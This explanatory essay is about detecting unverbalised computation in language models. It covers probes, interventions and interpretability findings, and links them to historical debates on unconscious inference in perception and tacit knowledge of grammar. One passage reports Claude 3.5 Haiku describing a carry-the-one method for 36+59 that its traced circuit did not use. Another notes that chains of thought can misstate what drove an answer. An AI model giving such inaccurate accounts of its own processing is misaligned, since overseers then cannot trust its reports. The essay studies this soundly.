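# How to find out what a language model computes but does not say

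## What an unverbalised computation is

A language model, the computer system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts how a text continues. It produces an answer piece by piece, and each piece takes a very large amount of arithmetic, almost none of which appears in the text. An unverbalised computation is a step that the model carries out or uses on the way to its answer without stating it. For example, a model can correctly answer how many legs the web-spinning animal has without writing the word "spider".

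Unverbalised steps matter because an answer often doesn't show how the model reached it, and the model's explanation may be wrong. But it is hard to justify the claim that a hidden step took place without relying on the model's own account. Philosophers and psychologists debated the same problem for human minds long before language models existed, especially in theories of vision, where they posited judgments that people make without noticing.

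### How a model produces its next word

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words so far. In its example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "so long and thanks for". The system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process on the longer text. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are single tokens, but the German word "Energieinhalt" takes three.

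Today's large models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network. Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers it calculates with (405 billion of them in Llama 3.1 405B), and these stay the same from one question to the next. For each token, the network also holds a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. Transformers usually have 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). An activation is the vector at one layer and one position in the text, and it changes with every input.

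Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feedforward network, which add to the vector at each position rather than overwrite it. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. For example, in a sentence about a chicken and a road, attention can add information about the chicken to the vector for "it". The feedforward network then works on each position separately. If *x* is the vector that enters the layer, attention computes an addition *a*, the feedforward network computes a second addition *f* from *x* + *a*, and the layer passes on *x* + *a* + *f* (leaving aside some rescaling). This running total, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

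A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to prediction. The network produces no text during the pass, so any step between input and prediction exists only in the activations.

Many models now write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes input to later forward passes, so a long calculation can be spread over many passes with its intermediate results written down. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes the chain of thought as hidden computation turned into a public sequence of tokens that the model can reuse, but cautions that the written steps may be wrong, may misdescribe what drove the answer, or may have no effect on what comes later. Writing also doesn't remove the hidden computation, because each written token is itself produced by a forward pass. Some newer designs let a model reason for several steps without writing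 anything. The model in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026), for example, has a small gate that selects at each step whether to write a token or feed the internal vector straight back in as the next input.

### Is 91 prime?

Suppose someone asks a model "Is 91 prime? Answer yes or no" and it replies "No", which is correct because 91 = 7 × 13. The network may have found those factors, recalled from its training text that 91 is not prime, or guessed. Guessing "No" would be right for 69 of the 90 two-digit numbers, because only 21 of them are prime.

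The model wrote nothing between the question and the answer, so if it factored 91, it did so without verbalising it. But it could have correctly answered "No" without finding a factor. For any odd prime *p*, 2^(*p*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, which proves that 91 is not prime without identifying 7 or 13 as a factor. It would be surprising if a chatbot worked this way, but because it is possible, the right answer alone does not show that the model found 7.

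The user now asks how the model knew, and it writes that 7 × 13 is 91. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is much less reliable as a self-report, a statement about the model's own processing. The model produces the explanation in new forward passes, with its own "No" already in the input, and it may be multiplying 7 by 13 for the first time. The explanation could also draw on the earlier computation, because attention gives the later passes access to activations at earlier positions. The user can't tell from the sentence which happened. The model's ability to produce the factors now is a reason to think it could have used them a moment earlier, but it doesn't prove that it did. The user would have the same problem if the model had written "I guessed".

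A researcher with access to the activations could train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from them. Suppose the researcher trains it to output the smallest factor of many composite numbers other than 91, then applies it to the activations for 91 and gets 7. The activations then contain enough information for a classifier to get 7, but so does the number 91, and a powerful enough probe could be doing the factoring itself. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found a related problem in real models. Every token that Merin varied in a set of word problems, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence, left a readable trace in the activations at the end of the prompt, so a probe that seems to detect a computed value may be detecting the inputs to it.

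A failed probe also proves little. Merin's standard probes identified a digit copied from the question only 12 to 27 percent of the time, where chance is 10 percent. Merin showed that the digit was present by comparing prompts that differed only in that digit, which gave an average accuracy of 79 percent or higher in all four models.

A researcher can learn more by intervening, which means changing an internal state and observing the effect on the output. Suppose the researcher removes whatever the probe read as "7", and the answer flips to "Yes" while the model still correctly answers that 91 is odd. That would be good evidence that the state mattered to the answer, which the reply, the self-report and the probe could not provide. It would also be strong evidence against a blind guess. It would not show whether the model worked out the factor or recalled it, since the answer could depend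 on the 7 in either case. If the answer stayed "No", the factor may have played no part, or the network may have had another route to the same answer.

### Unwritten, unreportable, misreported and unused

Talk of "hidden reasoning" runs together several situations that call for different evidence.

In the mildest case of unverbalised computation, a step does not appear in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an example, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises for a general audience. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers swapped the internal vector associated with "spider" for the one associated with "ant", the output changed to "6". Across fifty prompts with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the matching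 answer in 70 percent of trials, so the middle step affected the answer in most of them. The remaining trials are hard to interpret because a swap can fail even when the model used the step.

A model may be able to easily state a step that it did not write down. In the same experiments, Claude continued passages with lines of a regular width and broke its own lines at about the right column. This requires some record of the character count, but Claude wrote no number. When asked for the count in one such passage, it correctly answered 46.

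Calling a step unreportable is a much stronger claim than calling it unverbalised. It means that the model uses the step but cannot state it correctly even when asked. This is hard to establish because it has to hold for every reasonable way of asking. A model may fail to name a step because the question was unclear or because training made a stock answer more likely, and a better question might get the model to state it.

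Misreporting happens on a particular occasion, so one transcript can be enough to show it, provided there is independent evidence of what the network did. The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, computes 36 + 59. One pathway estimates that the result is around 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is partly right, since the network does add the last digits, but the traced circuit uses a rough estimate where the description has a carried 1. The description is therefore not faithful, because it misstates the role the steps played in producing the answer.

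Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, by imitating explanations in its training text. If so, the model may well be unable to report the two-pathway method, though one question and one reply are not enough to establish that. The tracing is also limited, because it relies on a simplified stand-in for the model and, by the researchers' estimate, gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

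The last situation is almost the reverse of a hidden step, because information can be read from the activations but has no effect on the output. Merin gave the model Qwen2.5-7B prompts that asked for the capital of the country in which a named city lies, so the model had to identify the country without writing it. At an earlier position, the country could be read from the activations and the model used it. At a later position, a probe still read the country with 92 to 100 percent accuracy, but replacing the model's entire state at that token did not change the answer. A researcher who probed only the later position would have identified the right country but not where the model used it.

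Whether a vector is "unused" also depends on the task. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced its internal vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The vector for "Spanish" was readable in both cases and affected the output only in the first. Something else in the network evidently kept the continuation in Spanish.

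### Content and procedure

Suppose all the evidence about 91 showed that a 7 was present in the activations and that the answer depended on it. We would then know what the network represented at that point (the content), but not which operations put the 7 there (the procedure). Several procedures could produce the same content. The network might have tried dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn. It might have used the fact that 91 is 100 − 9, a difference of two squares, and therefore (10 − 3) × (10 + 3). Or it might have retrieved "7 × 13" whole from its parameters.

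Different methods of addition can produce the same answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and concluded that they represent numbers along a helix and add by manipulating it, using what they call the "Clock" algorithm. This differs from the rough estimate and last-digit lookup in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue for a cruder method, in which the model looks only one digit ahead to judge whether there will be a carry. All of these methods get most ordinary sums of two numbers right, so we can't tell which one a model uses just from its correct answers to such sums.

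Mistakes can be more informative. In 345 + 255, the tens digits add to 9, so whether the result begins with 5 or 6 depends on the ones column, and a method that looks only one digit ahead has to guess. Baeumel and colleagues found that this heuristic does fairly well with two numbers but fails with more, where carrying is more complex. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a similar failure in a one-layer network that Quirke and Barez had studied. The network could add five-digit numbers but got rare cases wrong, such as 77778 + 22222, where a 1 must carry through four digits.

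Evidence about procedure also varies in detail. Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 when given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* traces the values 21, 42 and 49 to successively later layers, with interventions that confirm the order. This is evidence for the sequence of operations, but it doesn't show how the network got 21 from 4 and 17. It could have used the helix, the lookup table or plain memory.

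A network can also use more than one procedure at once. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and alongside it a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A model that answers "No" about 91 could likewise be recalling the fact and finding a factor in the same forward pass.

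## Unnoticed judgments in theories of perception

People effortlessly see how big things are, and most couldn't explain how. For almost two thousand years, writers on vision have suggested that we judge size, distance and shape without noticing that we are judging. Others have objected to crediting people with reasoning they have never been aware of. Much of the dispute was about evidence, since nobody could settle it by asking people what they had noticed.

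### Size at a distance

Suppose a disc 1 metre wide hangs 10 metres from an observer, and a disc 2 metres wide hangs 20 metres away. An object's visual angle is the angle between the lines from the eye to the object's two edges. For a disc of width *s* that faces the observer at distance *d*, the visual angle *θ* satisfies *s* = 2*d* tan(*θ*/2). Both discs have the same visual angle, about 5.7 degrees, because the far disc is twice as wide and twice as far away. In good light the observer still sees that the far disc is bigger.

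Euclid had equated apparent size with visual angle, which would make the two discs look the same size. The astronomer Ptolemy disagreed in his *Optics*, written around the year 160. According to Hatfield's history of these theories, *Perception as Unconscious Inference* (2001), Ptolemy thought that we see such objects at their real sizes when we can detect the difference in distance. By the formula, a visual angle of 5.7 degrees gives a width of 1 metre at a distance of 10 metres, and 2 metres at 20. An observer who wrongly took the far disc to be 10 metres away should therefore see it as 1 metre wide.

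So visual angle alone doesn't determine how big a thing looks. The same evidence gives less support to the claim that something in the observer combines an angle with a distance. In the 1960s the psychologist James Gibson argued that the light from an ordinary scene carries more information than Ptolemy's analysis allows. On a floor of equal tiles, for example, a box one tile wide covers the width of one tile wherever it stands, so an observer could get its size from the tiles without first working out its distance. Before Gibson, most theorists accepted Ptolemy's geometry and argued over what kind of process combines angle and distance.

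Ptolemy wrote little about the process. He believed that the eye sends out rays and feels their length, so that we sense distance directly, and he left the rest to a "governing faculty". His *Optics* survives in a Latin version of an Arabic text, where the word for this step is *existimare*, to estimate. Hatfield and Epstein cite a modern editor's view that Ptolemy did not mean a fully conscious judgment separate from sensation, and they warn against reading later theories into him (*The Sensory Core and the Medieval Foundations of Early Modern Perceptual Theory*, 1979).

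### Judgments too quick to notice

Ibn al-Haytham, whom Latin writers called Alhazen, gave a much fuller account around 1030. He thought that light travels into the eye, and that sight alone takes in only light and colour and the direction they come from. Seeing anything else requires a further act. We recognise something by comparing it with earlier cases, and when we use its known size to judge its distance, we rely on something we have learned. He held that the senses can neither compare nor learn, and concluded that the faculty of judgment must take part in seeing.

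He then had to explain why nobody notices these judgments. He answered that repetition has made them fast and habitual. We can discover that seeing involves judgment only by making another judgment, a slow and deliberate one about how we see, and in ordinary life we have no reason to do so. This is a fair reply to the objection that we are unaware of such judgments, but the lack of awareness isn't evidence for the theory, because a person who made no such judgments wouldn't notice any either.

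Ibn al-Haytham also had to explain how seeing could be an inference when it involves no words. Suppose someone exclaims, "How effective this sword is!" A listener immediately understands that the sword is sharp. A logician would supply a general premise, that every effective sword is sharp, and derive the conclusion from it. The listener doesn't recite the premise or put the steps in order, but according to Ibn al-Haytham she still infers the conclusion, because she remembers what the premise means and understands what she has just heard.

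The example makes a good case that people can infer without going through the steps in words. It is less helpful for vision. The listener could tell us why she thinks the sword is sharp, and she would stop drawing that conclusion if she came across an effective sword that was blunt. But few people can state the rule that relates size, angle and distance, and it isn't obvious that they ever knew it.

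René Descartes held a similar view six centuries later. In his own *Optics* (1637), he wrote that we judge an object's size from the size of its image at the back of the eye, together with our knowledge or opinion of its distance. He thought that we acquire the habit of making these judgments in infancy, and that they are the same kind of judgments we make as adults.

Illusions are a problem for this view. A straight stick half under water looks bent even to an adult who has felt it and knows it is straight. If the same intellect makes both judgments, we would expect the knowledge to correct the appearance. Descartes replied that in such cases the intellect forms no new judgment and follows a habit from childhood. But a habit that no longer responds to what the person knows is hard to distinguish from a mechanism that never involved judgment. Hatfield notes that Descartes also explained some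 distance perception by such a mechanism, in which the brain state that turns and focuses the eyes directly causes the idea of distance. Seeing would feel equally effortless whether it relied on unnoticed reasoning or on this mechanism.

An unnoticed judgment could be one that we are briefly conscious of but don't attend to or remember, or one that is never conscious. Descartes must have meant the first kind if his views are consistent, because he also claimed that we can't have a thought without being conscious of it at that moment, as Prata (2023) points out in *Franz Brentano's Rejection of Unconscious Mental Phenomena*. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid later said that we are conscious of the flat appearances of objects, but that they pass so quickly that they leave no trace in memory. Other theorists posited operations that are never conscious. If we ask people what they noticed,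 we get the same answer in either case.

### Lines and angles that nobody sees

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley, in *An Essay towards a new Theory of Vision* (1709), attacked the standard account of how we see that something is near. When both eyes look at an object, their lines of sight meet at an angle. For eyes 6 centimetres apart, the angle is about 11 degrees for an object 30 centimetres away and about 1 degree for an object 3 metres away. Writers on optics held that we perceive the distance from this angle. The relation between angle and distance is geometrical, so a person could in principle know it before ever seeing anything.

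Berkeley argued as follows:

1. We don't see distance immediately. A line that points straight away from the eye projects a single point onto the back of it, however long the line is.
2. When the mind perceives something that it doesn't perceive immediately, it does so by means of some other idea. For example, we see that a man is ashamed by seeing him blush.
3. An idea that we don't perceive can't be the means of perceiving another. Someone who misses the blush can't see the shame through it.
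4. We don't perceive the lines and angles. Berkeley wrote that mathematicians would tell him "in vain" that he did, so long as he was conscious of no such thing.
5. So we don't perceive distance by means of lines and angles.

Step 3 is the weak point. A blush is evidence of shame, and an observer has to notice evidence to use it. But something can also cause us to see what we see without our noticing it. A defender of unnoticed judgments can accept that the angle is not an "idea" in Berkeley's sense (something we are aware of) and still hold that it affects how far away the object looks. The argument then rules out only conscious reasoning from the angle, and Ibn al-Haytham and Descartes never claimed that we reason from it consciously.

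Berkeley's own explanation was association, or "suggestion". We feel our eyes turn inward when we look at something close, and we find out by touch how far away it is. After enough repetitions, the feeling brings the distance to mind immediately. Other cues, such as the faintness of a far-off object or the number of houses and fields in between, work the same way. None of these has a necessary connection with distance. If experience had paired the feeling in the eyes with a different distance, the feeling would now suggest that distance. The perceiver doesn't need to understand why the feeling and the distance go together, whereas someone who infers one thing from another has to grasp what each means.

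Hatfield observes that Berkeley's appeal to awareness seems weak, because most people don't notice the process of suggestion either. He offers the possible defence that we pick up some simple habits, such as a way of walking, without ever knowing we have them, while tasks that involve thinking need our attention before they become automatic, and nobody remembers once having to do geometry in order to see. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on a generalisation about how people learn that might be false, whereas Berkeley had presented step 3 as simply evident.

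Berkeley also had more ordinary evidence, from lenses. According to the standard account of seeing with one eye, the less the rays from an object spread out as they reach the eye, the farther away it looks, and parallel rays make it look infinitely far away. A lens can make the rays converge, which should make the object look even farther away, but the mathematician Isaac Barrow had reported that it looks near. Berkeley explained that the converging rays blur the object, and blur suggests nearness because very close objects also look blurred. A perceiver who reasoned correctly from the rays would not make this mistake. But the mistake doesn't rule out all unnoticed judgment, because the perceiver might be judging by a cruder rule, that blurred things are close.

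### Inference from forgotten experience

Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, combined the two sides in the 1860s. He called the process unconscious inference and thought that association carries it out. On his theory, each nerve fibre from the retina produces a sensation with a hue, an intensity and a "local sign", a quality unique to that fibre. At first we cannot tell from the local signs where things are. As we move our eyes and hands, we gradually learn, for instance, that light on the right side of the retina comes from the left. This rule is the general premise of an inference, a new sensation is the other premise, and the conclusion is that we see something on the left.

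In *The Facts of Perception*, a lecture from 1878, Helmholtz explained why he called these inferences unconscious. Their general premise need not be a sentence. It comes from a series of experiences, each of which reached consciousness only as a sense impression and has long been forgotten. He compared this with learning a native language. A child learns words from examples of their use, and as an adult understands them without knowing when or from what examples he learned them. Similarly, Helmholtz wrote, an attentive observer forms images of what is characteristic in the things that interest him, and afterwards knows no more about how those images arose than the child knows about the examples that taught him words.

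On this account, introspection gives us the result but not how we got it. The comparison with language is persuasive because we have other evidence that language is learned. A German child who grows up among French speakers, for example, ends up speaking French. For vision, Helmholtz reported that people born blind who gained their sight through an operation could not tell a circle from a square by sight until they had touched the shapes. He also noted that a newborn needs several days to learn which way to turn its head to reach its mother's breast. He acknowledged as an objection that many newly hatched animals move surely from the start, and he admitted that nobody knew what guided them.

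This evidence supports the view that we learn to see, at least in part. But Berkeley held that view too, and predicted that a person born blind who later gained sight would at first get no idea of distance from it. The evidence doesn't show whether we learn to make inferences or only form associations. Helmholtz had less reason than most to separate the two, because he explained inference by association. For Berkeley, an inference depends on what the ideas mean, while an association depends only on their having occurred together. By that standard, Helmholtz's process looks like association.

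By the time of the lecture, Helmholtz had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference" because the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and his followers used it for an idea he considered obscure and unjustified. He still thought that the elementary processes he had used the phrase to describe were the basis of all thought.

### Proving an unconscious act

The German philosopher Franz Brentano, in *Psychology from an Empirical Point of View* (1874), disputed the idea that thinking rests on unconscious processes. He did not find an unconscious mental act contradictory, and compared it to an act of seeing that nobody sees. What he denied was that anyone had shown that such acts exist. Prata sets out the four routes by which, according to Brentano, people had tried to prove it:

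1. Some fact of experience requires an unconscious mental act as its cause.
2. Some fact of experience must produce a mental act as its effect, although none appears in consciousness.
3. Our consciousness of a mental act weakens as the act weakens, so it may reach zero while the act still has some strength.
4. If every mental act were the object of another mental act, the series would never end, so some acts must be unconscious.

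The unnoticed judgments of vision belong to route 1, since theorists posit them as causes of what we see. Brentano set three conditions on such an argument. The fact must be well established, the unconscious act must explain it, and every other explanation must be extremely improbable. It is well established that we see the far disc as larger. An unnoticed judgment would explain this if we could say what makes the judgment and how it changes what we see. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because Berkeley had already described one alternative and Descartes another.

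The American psychologist William James added to the alternatives in chapter 6 of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he rejected ten supposed proofs of unconscious mental states. Suppose someone thinks of A and then of C, but doesn't remember thinking of B, the natural link between them. James replied that B may have been conscious for an instant and then forgotten, or that the brain process that usually accompanies B may have led to C without any thought of B. He gave the second kind of answer for vision. When a distant man casts a small image on the retina, we see a man of normal size far away. According to James, the sense impression directly excites a part of the brain whose activity accompanies the finished perception, with no mental step in between. The mechanism is either inborn or acquired by habit.

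These replies show that the proofs failed, since a proof has to exclude the alternatives, but not that James's alternatives are true. A thought that someone forgets at once is about as hard to check as one that was never conscious, and psychologists later needed experiments to find out how far people's reports of their own thinking can be trusted. The appeal to the brain also leaves much of the question open. If the brain process takes in an angle and a distance and produces a size, a defender of Helmholtz can say that this is the hidden operation Helmholtz meant. The defender and James would then disagree mainly about whether to call it mental. James thought this mattered a lot, because unconscious mental states seemed to him "the sovereign means for believing what one likes in psychology".

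The best-known example of route 2 comes from Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written around 1704. Leibniz argued that when we hear the roar of the sea, we must hear the sound of each wave a little, although we could not notice any one wave alone. Otherwise we would not hear a hundred thousand waves, since a hundred thousand nothings can't make something. He concluded that we have countless "small perceptions" that are too faint or too numerous to notice individually.

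James called this a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member. A pound weight may tip a balance that an ounce weight does not move at all. Likewise, the waves together may produce a perception although none would alone. Leibniz could correctly answer that each wave at least moves the air in the ear, so the body registers it in some way. But he needed each wave to produce a perception, and a movement in the ear may not be one.

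Brentano's conditions for route 2 are designed for this kind of case. We have to rule out that the act was conscious and then immediately forgotten. The cause must be exactly the same in kind as the causes that produce conscious acts. Whatever kept us from being aware of the act must not have prevented the act itself. The last condition is the hardest for Leibniz's argument to meet, because the faintness of a single wave might explain equally well why we don't notice perceiving it and why we don't perceive it at all.

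Brentano's reply to route 3 was weaker. To show that there are unconscious mental acts, this route needs an act that has some strength while our consciousness of it has none. He claimed that the two strengths always correspond, so an act with any strength comes with some consciousness. Prata objects that we know of this correspondence only from conscious acts, and these can't rule out an unconscious one.

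Leibniz had also used a version of route 4. He argued that if we had to reflect on every thought, we would reflect on each reflection without end and never get to a new thought. Brentano answered that no further act is needed, because hearing a sound already includes an awareness of the hearing. This answers the regress objection, but it doesn't show that every mental act includes an awareness of itself. Brentano conceded that we can conceive of hearing a sound without being aware of hearing it.

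### Machinery, content and experience

Hatfield tests theories of unconscious inference with three problems, which together make Brentano's demand for a real explanation much more specific.

A theory first needs an account of what carries out the inference. Ibn al-Haytham and Descartes answered that it is the same faculty we reason with. This requires only one faculty, but makes it puzzling that illusions persist. The twentieth-century psychologist Irvin Rock discussed an example, the Gelb effect. In a dark room, a black disc looks white if a spotlight falls on it alone. When someone moves a piece of white paper into the light, the disc looks black. When the paper is taken away, the disc looks white again, although the observer now knows it is black.

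Rock concluded that perception has its own rules and concepts, separate from ordinary thought, and that it relies on what is in front of the eyes at the moment. The philosopher Jerry Fodor likewise placed perceptual inference in modules largely insulated from what the person knows. This fits the fact that illusions persist even when people know about them, but the older theories were simpler. They relied on an ability to reason that people plainly have, whereas Rock and Fodor had to posit additional reasoning systems. The persistence of an illusion is also equally compatible with a mechanism that doesn't reason at all.

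The premises and conclusions of an inference also need content, and colour is the clearest case. Ibn al-Haytham had already noticed that the light from an object mixes the object's own colour with the colour of the light falling on it. At a single wavelength, the light reaching the eye is *L* = *I* × *R*, where *I* is the light falling on the surface and *R* is the fraction the surface reflects. If *L* is 20 units, the surface might be reflecting a fifth of 100 units or half of 40. The eye receives the same amount in both cases, yet within limits we see a surface as keeping its colour when the lighting changes.

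In 1986 Laurence Maloney and Brian Wandell showed mathematically how a visual system could solve this problem approximately. Combinations of a few basic patterns can describe the way many natural surfaces reflect light, and they can describe many natural lights too. A system that exploits this could recover a surface's reflectance fairly accurately. Maloney and Wandell described such a system as estimating "surface reflectance functions". Hatfield doubts that the visual system could literally have the concept of a surface reflectance function. Human beings developed colour vision hundreds of thousands of years before anyone worked out the physics of reflectance, and early vision has no access to what physicists know.

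He suggests another reading, on which a state can carry information about reflectance simply by varying with it reliably. A computer keyboard similarly turns pressure into symbols, and takes the shift key into account, without understanding the symbols. On this reading, the mathematics correctly describes the result, but no inference takes place. Ptolemy's discs allow the same two readings, because a mechanism could produce sizes that fit *s* = 2*d* tan(*θ*/2) without a concept of an angle.

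The remaining problem is how a conclusion becomes an experience. If the visual system concludes that a disc is 2 metres wide, and the conclusion is something like a sentence, why does the disc look that size? Someone can believe that a stick in water is straight while it still looks bent. Helmholtz had an answer, because he thought the premises and conclusions of these inferences were sensations and images. That answer does not work for theories in which the inference takes place in an inner language. Rock said that the outcome is a percept and not a conclusion in words, but he did not explain how the inner descriptions produce one.

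Hatfield thinks that models without inference do somewhat better here. For example, in a network of simple connected units, neighbouring units can stand for neighbouring places, and the network can settle into a picture-like pattern without describing the scene in concepts. Its connections can make it follow a rule that is not stated anywhere inside it. But no theory he considers explains how brain activity gives rise to the experience of seeing.

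### What the dispute settled

Both sides relied on operations that people don't notice. Berkeley denied that people use geometry to judge distance because he wasn't conscious of doing so, but his own explanation relied on associations that most people have never noticed forming. James replaced unconscious inferences with brain processes, which people can't observe in themselves either. Being unaware of an operation therefore can't show that it didn't happen. At most, it counts against particular claims, such as that a person reasoned consciously and still remembers doing so.

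It proved much harder to show which operation takes place. Judgment, association and a bodily mechanism can all explain why the far disc looks bigger, and Hatfield concludes that neither a rule that fits perception nor a clever result is enough to show that perception involves inference. The most useful evidence came from cases where these explanations led to different predictions. Barrow's lens counted against correct reasoning from the rays, and the Gelb effect counts against a single faculty that uses everything the person knows. These cases excluded only particular versions of the judgment theory, and its defenders could still propose a cruder rule or a more isolated faculty. In 2001 Hatfield still considered the question open, though he thought opinion was slowly moving away from inference.

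## When a system counts as following a rule it cannot state

The theorists of vision argued over whether people make hidden judgments, but they did not agree on what would make such a claim true. In the 1960s linguists and philosophers took up that question for grammar. They had much better data, because a speaker can say whether almost any string of words sounds like a sentence of her language.

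English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into the question "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" by moving the "is" that belongs to the main clause to the front. If they moved the first "is" instead, they would ask "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which they don't. Few speakers could state the rule they follow, and young children follow it without knowing what a clause is.

Noam Chomsky argued in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) that every speaker has internalised a system of grammatical rules, but may not be aware of them or even able to become aware of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that this is called "tacit knowledge" because the people who supposedly have it can rarely, if ever, say what they know.

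Fodor proposed a test for tacit knowledge in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968). Suppose someone can tie her shoes but can't explain how, and the best simulation of her behaviour is a machine that works through a certain list of steps. According to Fodor, she then tacitly knows that list. But it is hard to decide which simulation is best. If a simulation only has to match her behaviour, several machines with different lists may do equally well.

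### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) turned this difficulty into an objection to Chomsky. He imagined two sets of rules for English, one old-fashioned and one modern, that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys in one Danish school learn English from the first set, and boys in another learn it from the second. They all end up sounding alike. Both sets fit the behavior of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it.

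Quine held that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it, and he called guidance "a matter of cause and effect". By this definition, rules of grammar don't guide native speakers, who never learned any. Their speech only fits the rules, as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. Chomsky needed something between fitting and guidance, a rule that guides people who can't state it. Quine asked what evidence could show that people follow one such rule rather than another that allows the same sentences.

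Quine was concerned with rules that agree on every sentence, so the example of the barking dog doesn't answer him. In that example, moving the first "is" and moving the main clause's "is" produce different questions, so we can tell which rule fits by listening to speakers. But suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. We could ask native speakers which division is right, but Quine pointed out that we don't yet understand the question ourselves. Until someone says what it means, the speakers' answers can't give us a test of what counts as the real division.

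Quine wanted evidence for tacit rules that went beyond which sentences people accept, and suggested that it might come from the changes or inferences they are disposed to make. He did not claim that such rules were impossible. Chomsky replied that evidence never fully determines a scientific theory, and that linguistics is no worse off than physics. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a consensus that this kind of reply succeeded, but disagrees with that consensus. The reply is fair, since nobody should demand certainty from linguists alone, but it doesn't answer Quine's question about what evidence would favour one of two equivalent grammars.

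Quine's definition of guidance also tied following a rule to being able to state it. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it stated a rule that its network had not followed. So a system might also follow a rule that it can't state, and we need a causal test that doesn't depend on anyone stating the rule.

### Ten names and ten predicates

The British philosopher Gareth Evans offered such a test in 1981, using a tiny invented language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy". *Fa* means that John is bald, and *Gb* means that Harry is happy. Any predicate can go with any name, so the language has 10 × 10 = 100 sentences.

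One speaker might understand a language of 100 sentences from a list with an entry for each sentence, while another might have an entry for each of its 20 words and a rule for combining them. Both speakers give every sentence the same meaning, so we can't tell them apart by testing what they take the sentences to mean.

Evans suggested that to credit a speaker with tacit knowledge of the 20 entries is to credit her with 20 dispositions, one for each word. *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* (Wright 1986) explains that, on this view, the right theory of what a speaker tacitly knows depends on the causal structure of the physical states behind her dispositions. In the speaker with word entries, a single state helps her understand all ten sentences that contain *a*. The other speaker understands those sentences through ten unrelated states.

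Losing entries affects the two speakers differently. If the first speaker loses one entry, she fails to understand one sentence and still understands the other 99. If the second speaker loses her entry for *a*, she fails on all ten sentences containing *a*, such as *Fa* and *Ga*. If she also loses *F*, she fails on 19 sentences in all, because *Fa* contains both *a* and *F*. The first speaker could also lose all ten sentences that share a name, but if ten of her entries disappeared at random, the chance of this would be less than one in a trillion.

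The two speakers also differ in how they learn. Suppose the language gains a new name, *k*, and both speakers find out that *Fk* means that Mary is bald. The speaker with word entries can now also understand *Gk* and the eight other new sentences, while the speaker with the list has learned only *Fk*. A learner who can tell names from predicates could acquire the whole original language from ten well-chosen sentences that use each word once, whereas someone learning the list would need all 100.

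This is a good answer to Quine, because it gives two equivalent grammars different observable consequences. But *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on this debate, describes a case found by Martin Davies in which the pattern of damage is misleading. A speaker has the list of 100 entries, stored in a square grid of memory cells that two kinds of nutrient keep alive. Suppose one nutrient flows along the rows, which correspond to names, and the other along the columns, which correspond to predicates. When the supply to the row for *a* fails, she loses all ten sentences with *a*, just as if she had lost a word entry, although she has no word entries. The sentences disappear together because of how the cells are fed, and the supply would fail in the same pattern whatever information the cells contained.

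Davies therefore looked at revision as well as loss. Suppose two speakers discover that *a* stands for Jack, not John. The speaker with an entry for *a* changes it once, which changes the meaning of all ten sentences containing *a*. The speaker with the grid has to correct ten cells. Revision can also distinguish theories that are more alike. In one version of the 20 entries, a separate rule governs how names and predicates combine; in another, each predicate's entry contains its own instructions for combining. If the language changed so that every sentence was about yesterday, the first version would need one revision and the second would need ten.

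The essay raises the possibility of an equivalent of the nutrients for revision too, perhaps a hidden mechanism that carries a correction from one cell to the nine others. This is possible, but the mechanism would have to carry the content of the correction (that *a* is Jack) to exactly the cells where it applies. If it did this reliably for every name, it would function as a reusable entry, and it is hard to see what it would lack.

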